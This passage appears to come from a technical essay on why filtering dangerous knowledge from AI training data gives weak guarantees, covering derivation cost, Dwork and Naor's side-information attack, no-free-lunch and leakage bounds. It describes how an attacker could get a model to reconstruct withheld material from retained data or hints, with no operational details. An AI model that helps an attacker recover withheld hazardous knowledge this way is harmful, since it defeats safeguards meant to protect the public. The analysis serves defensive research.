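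### Facts that only effort protects

This argument doesn't work for a fact that follows from retained science. If the retained data determine the answer, its conditional entropy given those data is zero, even if nobody has ever worked it out. Fano's inequality then sets no limit on how accurately a model can reconstruct the answer, and the only protection is the work needed to derive it.

Cryptographers often protect a secret only by making it hard to work out. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers. This product completely determines the private key, which stays secret only because the primes are hard to find. Cryptographers choose numbers large enough to make the known methods too slow, but a developer who deletes a chapter of chemistry from the training data cannot choose how hard it will be to reconstruct.

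The mathematics that AI proved in October 2026 shows how far the effort of deriving missing knowledge has fallen. Nobody had found these proofs before, so they were as absent from the training data as if a perfect filter had removed them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes OpenAI's release of 6 October, which contained results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems its unreleased model had tried. The model solved 63% of the 372 completely and special cases of another 27%. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech et al. very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

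OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, puts the total price of the tokens needed to find ten earlier results at about $2,000, or $200 each. The price per result therefore did not clearly fall between August and October. It is striking compared with human effort, since mathematicians had worked on some of these problems for decades.

A withheld result may be easier to derive than these were, because at least one person has already derived it. But the model failed on about nine problems in ten, and OpenAI told it exactly what to prove, whereas someone looking for withheld knowledge may not know what question to ask.

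Redaction is also least likely to work in mathematics, because everything follows from a few axioms and a computer can check the result. In chemistry, by contrast, predicting whether a process works at 80 degrees may require measurements that the filter removed and no calculation can replace. Some uncertainty then remains, and an attacker needs a laboratory. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of the October results, though he expected that people who understood the ideas would find some. The results are strong evidence about what a model can derive from text, but only weak evidence about experimental knowledge.

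A developer also cannot safely assume that a derivation will stay hard. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a standard assumption about a type of logic puzzle in which one must choose true or false for each of many variables to satisfy a list of conditions. It held that, in the worst case, the work needed to solve the puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof that the hypothesis is false. This does not make every such puzzle easy, because a method can beat exponential growth and still be too slow to use. But computer scientists had studied the hypothesis closely and used it to argue that many other problems are hard, while nobody has studied how hard it is to rederive the contents of a filtered chapter.

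Protection by effort is therefore temporary. Suppose a derivation costs $10 million today, an attacker can spend $1,000, and the cost falls tenfold each year. The protection then lasts four years, or two if the cost falls a hundredfold each year. A published model does not improve by itself, but its owner can give it more computing time or supply the retained documents to a newer model.

### Dwork and Naor's impossibility result

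The guarantees so far concern what a model learns from its data, but users also have side information. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that because of side information, no absolute guarantee of this kind can hold for useful data.

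In Dwork and Naor's example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is a secret. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. Knowing that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman reveals little by itself, but someone who also has the database can calculate her height. This works even if the database has no record of Gross, so deleting her record would not help.

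The proof generalizes this into a method. Suppose the secret is the code 7301, and the released data include a town's population, 2954, which the attacker did not know. Someone who knows both numbers adds them digit by digit, dropping any tens, and gives the attacker the result, 9255. If every population was equally likely beforehand, 9255 alone reveals nothing about the code. An attacker who also has the data can subtract 2954 digit by digit to get 7301.

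Real populations are not uniformly random, so Dwork and Naor use a function that extracts nearly random digits from many unpredictable answers. Another version tolerates errors, so adding noise to the answers does not prevent the attack as long as they remain roughly right. The attack usually requires little computation, so limits on the attacker's computing power offer no protection here.

The theorem has four main premises:

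- The release is useful, meaning that people can learn answers from it that they could not have predicted. In the simpler version of the proof, these answers must contain a little over three times as many bits of uncertainty as the secret has.
- A secret of the required length almost always exists.
- The release does not already reveal the secret to someone without side information.
- Someone who knows both the data and the secret supplies the hint.

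A corpus easily meets the first premise. A four-digit code has about 13 bits, so roughly 40 bits of unpredictable answers are enough, and a model learns far more than that from any useful corpus. The next two premises hold for a developer who has knowledge to withhold and has filtered it well.

The fourth is the weak point. Dwork and Naor call their attacker "arguably contrived", and a person who knows a dangerous procedure could publish it instead of encoding it. But people also give such hints by accident. If a director mentions that the meeting took place in France's third-largest city, a model that knows French geography can name Lyon. No filter can prevent this without deleting the geography. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that retained data will never help anyone reach the withheld item, but it does not show that any particular user has the right hint.

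Dwork and Naor conclude that a guarantee should be relative, as in differential privacy. Under differential privacy, Gross's height may still be disclosed, but her own record makes little difference to whether it is. A developer who withholds knowledge, however, cares whether a user can obtain it, regardless of which record is responsible.

### No free lunch

Kifer and Machanavajjhala's 2011 no-free-lunch theorem leads to a similar limit without any hint. The theorem is roughly that no release can both be useful and protect a secret under every possible assumption about how the data arose.

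If a release is useful, some possible datasets lead to visibly different releases. Suppose the secret has a different value for each of those datasets, and all of them are equally likely. The secret is then as uncertain as it can be before the release, but anyone can work it out from the release. Ruling out this case requires an assumption about how the data and the secret are connected in the real world.

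Suppose a contagious disease has infected either all ten members of a household or none of them. As with group privacy, noise that hides a change of one in the count of infected people will hardly hide a change of ten. A published count can therefore reveal one member's health even though that person's own record barely affects the count.

The theorem's central premise, that every connection is allowed, is too pessimistic for a real corpus. A developer can reasonably ignore the possibility that the population of Lyon encodes a method for making a toxin, for example. But many connections between retained and withheld science are real, and some are unknown. Although the theorem does not show that a particular corpus leaks, it shows that any guarantee for a useful corpus has to state which connections it excludes, just as a guarantee about derivable facts depends on the list of rules.

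### The limits of least privilege

Security engineers try to give each program only the access it needs for its job. In machine learning, this principle of least privilege would mean sharing a version of the data that serves one task and reveals nothing else. Stadler and colleagues proved that this is usually impossible.

Stadler and colleagues consider a setting in which a person shares a processed version of a record, such as numbers computed from a photograph, so that a company can predict a label. The label itself reveals some things about the person. In one set of face photographs, the label "attractive" was correlated with gender, so a company that learned the label could guess the person's gender slightly better. They accept this as unavoidable and ask only that the shared version reveal nothing more than the label does.

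The numbers provably reveal at least as much about some other attribute as they do about the label. For example, if they raise the chance of guessing the label from 50% to 80%, they also multiply the chance of guessing some other attribute by at least 1.6, even for someone who already knows the label.

Their experiments were consistent with this. They trained networks on photographs with 12 labelled attributes, using one attribute as the task and trying to infer the others. For every task, at least one other attribute leaked more than the network had gained on the task. When they trained the network to hide the attribute that leaked most, that attribute leaked less, but another then exceeded the limit.

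The main premise is that every label is possible for every record, as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. If the record determines the label, one can share the label alone and reveal nothing further. Language meets this premise fairly well, since many words could follow almost any passage.

The rest of the setting fits a corpus less well. The theorem concerns processed versions of individual records, whereas a developer publishes a model trained on billions of passages. It also treats every attribute other than the label as sensitive, but a developer who withholds one branch of virology is not trying to hide unrelated subjects such as medieval law. The theorem guarantees that something unintended leaks, so a developer cannot promise that a model contains only the knowledge its task requires. The leak need not involve the withheld subject, however, and the experiments show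 that hiding one named attribute can work.

### The price of a leakage bound

A developer could promise that little knowledge leaks, rather than none. In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) define such a bound for a model's answers. For each forbidden conclusion, they multiply the attacker's final confidence in it by the logarithm of the factor by which that confidence rose. The leakage is the sum of these products, averaged over the answers the model might give. A protection satisfies the bound ε if the leakage is at most ε for every set of k questions and for each of the attacker's possible starting beliefs on a given list. This ε measures information and differs from the ε in differential privacy.

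If an answer raises the attacker's confidence in the forbidden conclusion from 10% to 80%, the leakage is 0.8 × log₂ 8, or 2.4 bits. Suppose this is the most that a single answer can leak, and the developer wants to limit leakage to 0.12 bits per question. One method that Glukhov and colleagues analyse is to return the real answer with probability 0.12/2.4, or 5%, and otherwise return nothing. Where the method applies, honest users also get only 5% of the usefulness.

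Even if a cleverer method withheld less from honest users, it would still be subject to a proven limit. The amount an honest user learns from an answer is at most ε, plus an allowance for how much the user's question differs from the forbidden one, plus whatever the answer would teach an attacker about permitted conclusions. A vaccine researcher whose question is nearly the same as an attacker's would therefore get little help unless the answer also supported harmless conclusions.

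The same conflict arises when a developer filters a corpus, since the passages that would help an attacker most are often useful to researchers in the same field. The bound would be at least as hard to verify there, because doing so requires knowing what attackers already believe and finding the most revealing question anyone could ask. The 5% method also works only if an empty answer reveals nothing, but gaps in a corpus can be informative.

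### Three protections compared

The table sets out what a developer can expect from each protection when trying to withhold an item of knowledge.

| | Redaction | Noise addition | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it protects** | The documents, passages or training targets that the filter removes | Single values or mentions | One privacy unit, such as a sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| **Assumptions** | The filter finds every copy, and the withheld item is independent of everything else that shaped the model, or a known amount of uncertainty remains | Few passages mention the item, their errors are independent, and no unaltered evidence implies it | Few units contain the item, and the developer clips, samples and adds noise as the proof requires |
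| **Guarantee** | With independence, no gain over the baseline for any model; with known uncertainty, a minimum error rate; for derivable facts, none | A limit on what one mention reveals, which weakens with each further mention | One unit can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, plus δ, whatever side information the attacker has |
| **Cost** | Loss of useful neighbouring knowledge, and the work of finding the sources | False statements in the corpus or less accurate statistics | A much less capable model for the same computation, and poor recall of rare harmless facts |
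| **Typical failure** | A model derives the item from what remains | A reader averages the errors away | Many units contain or imply the item, so the model learns it as general knowledge |
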